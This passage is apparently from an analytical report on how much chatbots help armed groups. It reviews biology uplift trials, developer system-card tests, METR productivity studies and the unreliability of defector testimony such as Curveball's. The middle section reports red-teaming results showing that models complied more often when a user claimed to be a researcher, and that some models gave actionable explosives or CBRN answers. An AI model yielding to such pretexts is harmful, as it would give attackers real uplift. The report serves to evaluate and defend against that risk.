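In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices problems to solve at a computer, taken from eight benchmarks that evaluators normally use on models alone. Some were about how to fix an experiment that had gone wrong, while others required code or a long written design. Participants had up to 90 minutes for many of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

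The study had 57 participants. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just under 18 percent with it, a ratio of about 3.5. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rose from 5/95, or about 0.05, to about 0.22, which is roughly four times as high.

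The 4.16 figure and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 are therefore different statistics. For growing cells, their ratio of success rates is 1.25, but the odds ratio from the same numbers is about 1.8. The gap between the two studies is still large after this correction.

On questions about laboratory work with viruses, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. On questions about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for the experts. On molecular biology, the experts still scored higher than novices with AI. These comparisons favor the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30.

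Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with no human involved, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49.2 percent and the novices 25.3 percent. Many participants apparently passed on a model's answers and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8 percent on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. But a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that benchmark early, so the result may not show that people and models do better together on open-ended problems.

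The scores on written questions also come from very few people. Zhang and colleagues asked many questions, which reduces the effect of luck on any one question, but only ten people answered most of them. A different ten might have used the chatbots much better or worse.

AI didn't help on one benchmark, a long exercise in planning virology work. People without AI scored 58.2 percent, and people with it scored 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key research paper beforehand, so they didn't need AI to find it. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the exercise, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section.

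### Why the two biology studies disagree

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, which a chatbot could produce by itself for the participant to copy. Hong and colleagues counted living cells and correctly assembled DNA. If the cells were dying, a participant had to notice this, describe it to the chatbot or upload a picture, judge the reply, and carry out the advice by hand. Forty percent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture. Differences in the models can't explain much, since novices in both studies had the leading models of mid-2025.

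Baseline success rates also limited how large the ratio in each study could be. More than 55 percent of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the chatbot group had succeeded. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had a baseline of about 5 percent, which left room for a twentyfold increase. This limit doesn't explain the result for the three central tasks combined, where the internet group's success rate was also low. Participants had to complete all three, so someone who grew cells but failed to assemble the DNA counted as a failure.

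Both studies fit the idea that chatbots help most with finding out what to do. More participants in Hong and colleagues' chatbot group began tasks, and the group sent its first requests for supplies sooner, but it was no more likely to request the right ones. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit when participants already had the main source in front of them.

It's less clear whether better training would have changed the laboratory result. All of Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of instruction in using chatbots before the trial. Some then hardly used them and others used them heavily, but the heavy users did no better at growing cells. More skilful use might still help, and neither study tested the kind of user that months of practice in a dedicated unit could produce.

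If the results apply to armed groups at all, Zhang and colleagues' study is the better guide to tasks that end with an answer, such as understanding a manual or identifying a captured weapon from its description, and Hong and colleagues' to building something that has to work. The former fighters described both kinds of task.

### Requests based on terrorism cases

Neither biology study asked about the weapons that Boko Haram uses. Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, came closer.

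Published accounts differ on the size of the test. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), which announced the results, reports almost 2,500 prompts, while DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports more than 2,300. The most informative account is *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) by Adam Hadley, who directs both Tech Against Terrorism and the benchmark. He writes that the team graded nearly 2,500 responses from the 27 models, which suggests about 90 responses from each model rather than 2,500 different prompts.

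The team sent each request in three versions. The user said he wanted to cause harm in one, gave no harmful purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third.

Full refusals made up 57 percent of replies, and another 15 percent began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Graders judged a third of replies usable. If none of those were full refusals, then about one reply in ten was neither a full refusal nor much help, and a refusal rate alone would not count these bad answers.

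Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42 percent when he said the same requests were for research. Compliance is a separate measure from the share of replies that were usable, which was 32 percent, because a model can comply and still give a poor answer. DW nonetheless presents the 42 percent as a rise from the 32 percent.

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four were closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. The two models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, but they don't account for the overall result. Leaving them out would raise the share of full refusals only to about 61 percent, assuming every model received the same number of requests. A simple average over the models is still an odd measure of danger, because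 attackers can try several and keep the one that answers best.

The models' safeguards were weaker on topics other than explosives. Hadley reports that models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Juelich's interviewees described using chatbots for tactics and logistics as well as bombs, so refusals concentrated on explosives would leave much of that use unblocked.

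### Why a usable answer is not yet uplift

Besides checking whether models answered, Tech Against Terrorism automatically ran equivalent web searches for each prompt, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer. This is a serious attempt to answer the objection that everything is already on the internet, but a web search is too low a baseline for a group like ISWAP, which has its own bomb-makers and engineers.

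However, the comparison is between two sets of information. Hadley first defines uplift as the difference a model makes to the information a person asks for. In the same passage, he describes it as how far a reply moves someone towards an outcome they couldn't otherwise have reached, or couldn't have reached as quickly or reliably. The pilot measured uplift in the first sense, and someone would still have to use the answer to reach an outcome.

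If a group's truck breaks down, a chatbot might give it better repair instructions than a web search would. Those instructions add nothing if the group's mechanic already knows how to fix the truck or if the group can't get the spare part. If they contain a mistake that nobody notices, the repair may go worse than it would have without them. They raise the chance of success only if the lack of instructions was holding the group back and someone can follow them. Hong and colleagues tested whether people could follow instructions in biology, and most participants didn't finish, even though they could ask several leading models as many questions as they liked.

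Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that a person could act on. One such answer may be all an attacker needs. But a beginner who receives one accurate answer among several bad ones may not be able to spot the mistakes and know which answer to trust. The test included no beginners, so it does not show whether they could.

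The benchmark could also understate uplift because it tests single requests. Hadley argues that small bits of help accumulate over a long conversation, including encouragement to someone having doubts. He told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that AI changes the "speed, ease and comprehensiveness."

Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that faster information was unlikely to make an attack more successful. He and Hadley may both be right if AI mainly provides volume uplift, meaning more attempts with the same chance of success. Finding out would require giving people a task and recording how long they take.

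### Trials by developers and governments

AI developers run some trials of this kind before releasing a model and describe them in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe several trials, all small, in which participants generally used versions of the models without the usual safety training.

For its April card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the ten with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the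 internet.

Nobody in the trial produced a complete plan, and the best one still had two critical failures. If success means a plan that would work, p1 was zero for everyone, even though the plans had improved. The improvement could still matter, because a persistent group could correct mistakes one at a time, and a plan with four mistakes is closer to working than one with six or seven. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect plan, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

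Users of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, about one fewer than users of the newer Opus 4.6. The difference may be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 users doing the work over four days instead of three. A difference of one failure between two groups of ten is weak evidence about which model is more dangerous.

In the April card, Anthropic also measures uplift against an unusual baseline, which is what people could have done with the tools available in 2023. This is a sensible way to estimate how much AI has changed since then, but it's less useful for deciding how much one new release adds, because someone denied the new model in 2026 could still use older and competing models.

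The June card, on Claude Mythos 5, describes a chemistry trial in which seven PhD chemists could use the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group and calls the overall level moderate, but gives no scores for either group. Because the baseline comes from only three people, one unusually good or careless chemist would account for a third of it. In a separate biology exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps.

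In a defensive exercise from Anthropic that month, six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an invented plant disease. Three were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with a general microbiologist beat all three expert teams. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

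This suggests that AI can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but every team had the model and graders only estimated the time needed without AI, so the exercise has no measured p0. Anthropic repeated it for its September card on Claude Mythos 5.1, with two expert teams and three general teams. The experts did slightly better, although the best general team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise. That seems fair for a planning exercise, and the change between June and September is about what one would expect with so few teams.

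MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to conduct independent risk assessments. Adding participants would help most in the trials that already have an internet-only arm, because those results depend on so few people.

OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 includes several newer biology tests that involve no human user. Turner (2026) quotes descriptions of three in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another tests whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms the model can carry out alone. If automated equipment took over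 the handwork, many of the difficulties that Hong and colleagues' novices faced would disappear, so this last test may be a better guide to future risk than another trial with students. However, it is only a simulation, and a user would still need access to the equipment.

The UK AI Security Institute has also studied hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 among earlier studies, which they describe as rare and either very small or short. In July 2026, the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of hacking by the Chinese model Kimi K3. Hadley reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Those figures measure what the models could do themselves, not how much a human attacker would gain by using one.

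### Conventional weapons and battlefield tactics

These human trials all concern biology or chemistry. None compares people with and without AI on conventional explosives, firearms, drones or battlefield tactics, which made up most of what the former fighters described. The public tests that do cover conventional violence score the models' answers, but nobody tried to use those answers. These tests include the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and the one reported in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. In the test Gizmodo reported, a chatbot refused a request because of a worrying pattern in the user's earlier questions. Single-question tests like Tech Against Terrorism's can't detect this kind of refusal.

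Developers and governments have mostly tested for larger disasters. Hadley writes that the American government's testing agreements with the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and include terrorism only where it overlaps with one of those. Developers do pay some attention to extremism. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists it as a category of forbidden content and that Anthropic included it in red teaming for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These are checks on what a model will output. Governments may have run secret trials on conventional weapons, but outside researchers can't use the results.

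Researchers could study some of the gap without using weapons. They could give mechanics a faulty motorcycle engine, let half of them use a chatbot, and record who repairs it and how long they take. Trainee officers could plan the movement of supplies in a war game with and without AI, and judges who didn't know which plans were made with AI could score them. Although these trials wouldn't reproduce an insurgency, they would be closer than cell-culture experiments to the engine faults and supply problems that Boko Haram's members say they asked chatbots about.

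## How well people judge the help they got from AI

To say how much AI helped, a former fighter has to estimate p0, his group's chance of success without it. He may have reasons to lie, but an honest person can also get the answer wrong. The best evidence on honest mistakes comes from software developers and other volunteers, because researchers have asked them about AI's effect and also measured it.

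### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the trial between February and June 2025. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from a project they knew well, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers logged their time and usually recorded their screens. They finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

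Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers were in a better position to judge than most former fighters. They had switched between working with and without AI on similar tasks within the same few months, and had logged the times that showed the slowdown. METR interviewed them between one day and about six weeks after their last task, whereas some of Juelich's interviewees were recalling events from at least two years earlier.

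The developers could tell how long a task had taken, but not how AI had changed that time. Their time logs were accurate; for tasks with usable recordings, the logs gave a slowdown of 24 percent and the recordings 25 percent. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take were also fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times whether or not they used AI.

One possible reason is that people notice the work AI does for them more than the work it creates. The recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence for this, since some developers said that AI made the work easier and others noticed no difference.

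An experiment with much simpler tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, provides more support for the second explanation. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had some people predict how long the tasks would take and others do them, with or without a chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, too little to rule out chance. However, people who used the chatbot reported less mental effort than those who didn't (1.74 compared with 2.36 on a seven-point scale).

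People were nearly right about how long the work would take without AI, predicting 99 seconds when it took 93.7. But they expected it to take 43.3 seconds with AI, and it took 86.2. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a little experience with AI strengthened this illusion. People who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely to think that the next ones would be faster without it.

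### What METR has measured since

The 19 percent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both results are consistent with no effect.

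Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think the real gain was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025.

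Developers did seem to have some idea of where AI would help. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Work records also suggest that AI now helps. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity. The firms' output rose by less, partly because colleagues spent longer reviewing the agents' code. Epoch AI, a research group, examined contributions to OpenAI's public Codex software up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without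 AI. These time estimates came from AI models, and nobody did the work without AI to check them.

People don't necessarily get better at judging how much AI helps them as the tools improve. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When they were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. Those two were among the most extreme respondents, so their cases are little evidence about the typical one.

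Survey answers can also change faster than the tools do. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. The tools improved over that year, so the fall probably had more to do with who answered or what they compared AI with. People who have used AI for a year may have forgotten how long their work took before.

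METR knows of only one study that asked people how AI affected their work and also measured that effect in a field experiment, using the same people and the same metric. That study is METR's own 2025 trial, so the clearest evidence that experienced workers misjudge how much AI helps them comes from 16 developers.

### What biology novices came to believe

Hong and colleagues asked the participants in their biology trial about chatbots in weeks 2 and 8. People without chatbots became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. People with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, even though their group was getting further on nearly every step.

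The two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of faith to the chatbots' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work. Participants may also have expected too much at the start. The measured benefit was modest, so the chatbot group's judgment may have become more accurate. But nobody in that group could see how they would have done without a chatbot. Someone who failed at the fifth step could not know that they might otherwise have failed at the third. People in the other group could blame their failures on the lack of a tool they had never tried on these tasks.

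Both groups most often named YouTube as helpful, ahead of any single chatbot. That makes sense for laboratory work, where watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. However, the chatbot group could split its answers between several companies' products, so it might not have named YouTube more often than all the chatbots combined.

If Boko Haram's members resembled these volunteers, those who only received AI's advice through a commander might rate it more highly than those who typed the questions. Researchers could test this by comparing what AI-team members and other former fighters say about the same operation. If the other fighters did rate the advice more highly, that would be another reason to give more weight to the AI team's opinions.

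### Where ratings and measurements agree

Self-reports sometimes agree with measured performance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board game in which players tried to hold as many of the 64 discs as possible. Players with AI help finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without, and rated their own performance higher. Across all players, ratings correlated moderately with scores (0.41). The AI-assisted players did not do reliably better in later rounds without help, so doing well with AI didn't mean they had learned from it.

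Staff at the design-software company Figma also found that people's ratings agreed with measured times when they tested one of its AI tools. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three tasks, with or without the tool. People with the tool rated the tasks as easier, and those who finished were about 20 percent faster than those who finished without it. The time comparison could be biased because it leaves out people who didn't finish, and the company has an interest in the result.

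In both studies, participants only had to say how well they had done or how hard a task had been. The researchers worked out how much of that was due to AI by comparing the two groups, whereas METR's developers had to make the comparison in their heads.

People can credit AI with help it didn't give even when they rate their own performance sensibly. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a computer-mouse task with sham AI support. They expected to do better with it, but afterwards they didn't rate their performance higher. Most still said they had noticed the AI's support, and they generally liked it. A fighter whose commander told him that a new plan came from AI might likewise see AI's influence in parts the commander had written.

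### Better questions for former fighters

Researchers can use people's accounts of what happened more readily than their guesses about what would have happened without AI. One developer in METR's study said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it himself, which a screen recording could confirm. Another said that an unfamiliar job would have taken three more hours without AI. A recording could not confirm this, because it would show only the work done with AI.

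An interviewer could ask a former fighter what the group typed, what answer came back and what people did next. The interviewer could also ask how the group handled the same problem before it had chatbots, how many attempts it made before and after, and whether anyone in the camp already knew the answer. The researcher, rather than the fighter, would then estimate from these answers how much AI helped.

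These answers could still be wrong, because METR's developers logged their time as they worked, and none of these studies tested whether people remember a chatbot conversation two years later. People also have trouble judging how much they use AI. Yu and colleagues found that people expected to use AI on 33 percent of simple tasks, while others who were given the choice used it on 47 percent.

The wording of questions also affects the answers, as METR's survey showed. A fighter who says AI made attacks "better" might mean that planning took less time, that fewer men died or that the group could attack more often. An interviewer should ask about each separately. METR also suggests asking managers about their staff, because managers may be less biased. In an armed group, the manager might be a commander who oversaw several units. METR hasn't tested whether managers judge better, however.

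### Deaths and failed raids

Fighters may be able to judge some effects that developers couldn't. A change of about a fifth is hard to notice when one task takes 20 minutes and the next takes four hours. It is easy to see that motorcycles that used to fall into a trench now clear it. Deaths and failed raids are as visible as the score in the board game, and fighters have far more reason than volunteers to pay attention to them.

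Raids are few and depend heavily on luck. Suppose a group has a 40 percent chance of winning any raid, and chatbots make no difference. If it carries out five raids before it gets chatbots and five afterwards, there is about a one-in-six chance that it will win at least two more raids after getting them than before. Its members would notice the improvement and could sincerely credit AI for it.

The timing of a change can also mislead people about whether it helped. Groups often try something new after a disaster, and the next operation would usually go better anyway, because disasters are rare. The group that lost 60 of its 200 men in one operation may be an example. If losses that heavy were unusual, it would probably have lost fewer men in the next raid whatever it did.

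A fighter's judgement is more trustworthy when a problem had lasted a long time and then disappeared soon after the group followed a chatbot's answer. If mechanics had failed for weeks to repair a vehicle and got it running the day after they asked a chatbot, they would have good reason to think it helped. They might have found the fault eventually without it, but they would at least know that weeks of work without AI had failed.

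Researchers can't correct for these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from fighters' estimates of how much AI helped. METR's developers overrated AI by 39 percentage points, but the biology novices lost faith in chatbots that were probably helping them a little. Results can also be biased by who is missing from a study. METR's second trial lacked some of AI's keenest users, which probably made its estimate too low. Interviews with former fighters leave out the dead, such as the eighteen riders who reportedly died practising the motorcycle jump. Leaving out anyone killed by following bad advice would make AI look more useful than it was.

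## How defector testimony goes wrong: Iraq, Liberia and northeast Nigeria

Even a former fighter who judges a chatbot's help correctly may give a researcher a false account of it. He may want to hide a crime or gain something from the conversation, or he may repeat a false story that he believes. Defector testimony, which is what people who have left a group or state programme say about its inner workings, has badly misled governments, but it has also revealed important things they had missed.

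### Why people who have left give wrong accounts

People who leave an armed group may not be typical of its members. Those who leave by choice are often disappointed with the group and may remember its projects, including its use of chatbots, as worse than they were. Researchers interview only those who live somewhere safe to visit and agree to talk. In a study about AI, people with a good story about AI are probably more willing to talk than people who barely noticed it, which would make AI use look more common than it was.

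People who hope for a reward usually exaggerate. A former fighter who thinks that money, asylum or a lighter sentence depends on how much he knows has a reason to claim to know more, and he will embellish whatever subject interests his questioner. Others exaggerate out of politeness, and an interviewer who asks "How did AI improve your attacks?" tells them which answer would be welcome.

Fear of prosecution can instead lead former fighters to understate the most dangerous uses of AI. Someone who could stand trial for building bombs may talk only about engine repairs. Alternatively, he may describe the bomb accurately but blame a dead commander, foreign trainers or the chatbot for it. Saying "AI told us" makes him sound less responsible than saying he worked out the design himself, so his account may overstate how much AI helped.

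Memory and hearsay add unintentional errors. A man who watched a colleague use a little-known chatbot in 2023 could easily recall it three years later as ChatGPT, because he has heard that name most often since. People who pass on what others told them tend to drop the doubts and keep the striking parts. Former fighters who live together in a camp for months also have time to settle on a common version of events. This needn't bias the story in any particular direction, but it makes their accounts agree, and a researcher may mistake that agreement for corroboration.

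Some of these errors raise the estimate of how much AI helped and others lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A study could overstate AI's help with the bombs that people admit to, and still miss other uses entirely because nobody will admit to them.

Fujii (2010), in *Shades of truth and lies*, argues that testimony about violence is valuable for more than its accuracy, and that researchers should also study its "meta-data", the spoken and unspoken thoughts and feelings that accompany an account. Drawing on nine months of fieldwork in Rwanda in 2004, she argues that meta-data show how people's present situation affects what they embellish, play down or withhold. If a former bomb-maker talks easily about foreign trainers but goes quiet about his own work, the researcher learns what he thinks is dangerous to admit. This helps the researcher interpret the rest of the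 interview, but it doesn't supply the missing facts.

Researchers make mistakes too. In *A Guide to Interviewing Terrorists and Violent Extremists*, James Khalil complains that they often accept answers at face value, say too little about how they found their interviewees, and draw conclusions that their samples can't support, and he cites a United Nations report on extremism in Africa as an example. *Reporting Practices of Journal Articles that Include Interviews with Extremists* (Harris, Simi and Ligon, 2016) reviewed 48 such articles and found that researchers in the field generally didn't explain their methods clearly enough. Readers can't tell which way a sample is biased unless they know who introduced the interviewees to the researcher and what those people expected in return.

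### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it also had mobile facilities for making them. After the invasion, investigators found neither. The 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq by the Silberman-Robb Commission, an official inquiry, traces the claim about mobile facilities almost entirely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball.

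German intelligence questioned Curveball, an asylum seeker in Germany, and passed the results to the US Defense Department. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the department sent out almost 100 reports based on his statements. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him directly. One reason they gave was that he spoke no English, but an American who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well.

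The Defense Department officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to trust him. The analysts checked whether his designs would work and whether his story fitted what they already knew. They believed the story because it was detailed, technically sound and consistent with their suspicions. In the October 2002 estimate they called him "credible", apparently meaning only that what he described was technically possible. A policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean that the agencies trusted him.

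One CIA officer suspected that hope of reward had affected Curveball's reports. In December 2002 she wrote to colleagues that he had been more forthcoming "when he needed resettlement assistance", possibly because he had been embellishing. She added that his information had improved noticeably over time and then declined after he received the equivalent of a green card. This timing was a good reason to find out more about him before going to war, but it didn't prove that he was lying. A truthful man might also lose interest in answering questions once he had his papers.

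The agencies also had evidence against his story. Images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. This wasn't absurd, since Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before. But an analyst who explains every contradiction this way can never discover that a source is wrong.

### How repetition came to look like corroboration

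Three other people had each supplied a single report about mobile facilities, and officials treated these reports as confirmation. One took back his story in October 2003. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Department warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The third described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars.

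Nearly everything came from Curveball, but the October estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the UN Security Council. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* reproduces a passage of his speech in which he says other sources had corroborated Curveball's eyewitness account, then describes three of them. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that the German officer in charge of Curveball's case was aghast at the speech.

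The number of reports probably added to the effect. The Silberman-Robb Commission criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles for the president, because a "daily drumbeat of reports" on one topic makes a claim seem confirmed even when every report has the same source. Newspaper coverage can do this too. The various press accounts of ISWAP's motorcycle jump apparently all come from one former commander.

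A CIA official's memorandum of December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe Curveball, that American contractors had replicated his laboratory design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, later investigated this claim and concluded that no replication had taken place and that the government had apparently produced only drawings (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. Similarly, a researcher who put a former fighter's question to the same chatbot and got a useful answer would learn only that the fighter's story could be true.

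Investigators discredited Curveball's account by interviewing his former supervisors, friends and relatives in Iraq and checking his travel records. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the secret programme. The people he named as its designers had never heard of him. He said he had been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but the records showed he was out of the country. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

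After American forces found two trailers in Iraq, officials showed him photographs of them, and he picked out parts that he said resembled the ones he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. An interviewer who shows a former fighter a page of company logos and asks which ones he saw in the training room could get equally unreliable answers. The former commander's memory of seeing OpenAI's logo would be better evidence if he brought it up himself.

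Distrusting every defector would also have led to mistakes about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, reports from defectors and other sources revealed a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had suspected. In 1995 the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, helped push Iraq into admitting that it had once produced large quantities of biological agents. UN inspectors had already confronted the government with evidence of suspicious imports, so Kamil's account was not the only evidence. Intelligence agencies were embarrassed at having missed so much, which made them more willing to believe Curveball.

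Unlike the analysts who trusted Curveball, Juelich met her interviewees herself and didn't get nearly all of her evidence from one person. But Curveball's technical detail had impressed those analysts, and several of Juelich's interviewees were also technical specialists. A specialist can describe a bomb or a drone convincingly whether or not a chatbot was involved.

### How many independent witnesses 27 people amount to

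Statisticians have a standard way of working out how much information is lost when sources share their mistakes. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the number of AI training sessions a group held. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have the same correlation, r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If their errors were independent, the average of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent witnesses:

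m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of 27 witnesses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the effective number of independent witnesses, m, is 27. It falls to 7.5 if r is 0.1 and to about 3 if r is 0.3. If r is 1, every witness makes the same mistake and m is 1, which is also roughly what the 100 reports from Curveball, a single source, were worth.

Interviewing more people of the same kind soon stops helping. If r is 0.3, the effective number stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.3, even with a thousand witnesses. Finding people who have had no contact with one another helps much more. Suppose 14 of the 27 came from ISWAP and 13 from JAS, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each faction but none between them. The effective number would then rise to nearly 6. It would fall back towards 3 if former members of the two factions had compared stories after leaving.

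The value of 0.3 is an illustrative assumption, and the correlation would vary between questions. Former members who lived in different camps might make unrelated mistakes about the date of a training session but repeat the same rumour about who paid for it. In the formula, r is the correlation between mistakes, so agreement among people who all saw the same thing doesn't raise it. But a researcher who hears 27 matching accounts can't tell whether the people saw the same thing or share the same mistake.

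Three good witnesses may be enough to establish that a training session took place, but they are less useful for estimating how much AI helped, because individual answers are likely to vary widely. The formula also doesn't correct for a bias that everyone shares. If all 27 overstate AI's help by half, their average will be too high by half, even if they have never met.

### A check on survey answers in Liberia

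In Liberia, Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016) tested whether people with violent pasts report their own behaviour accurately, and found that their answers were largely accurate. The study, *Measuring the measurement error*, surveyed high-risk young men, many of them former fighters, after an experiment that assigned them to receive cash, therapy, both or neither. Men who had received cash or therapy reported less crime and other sensitive behaviour.

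That result would be worthless if the treatment had mainly taught the men to give respectable answers. Suppose that 40 percent of untreated men and 30 percent of treated men steal, a difference of 10 percentage points. If a tenth of the thieves in each group deny it, the survey gives 36 and 27 percent, a difference of 9 points. But if a third of the thieves in the treated group deny it, the survey gives 36 and 20 percent, and the treatment appears to reduce theft by 16 points instead of 10.

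To check this, local researchers spent several days with a random subset of the sample after the survey. They built trust with each man, talked to him about four sensitive behaviours and two kinds of spending, and compared what he told them with his survey answers. The men had hidden little in the survey about most of the sensitive behaviours, and those who had received cash or therapy were no more likely to hide things than the others. But the men had under-reported their spending, especially in the group that had received nothing.

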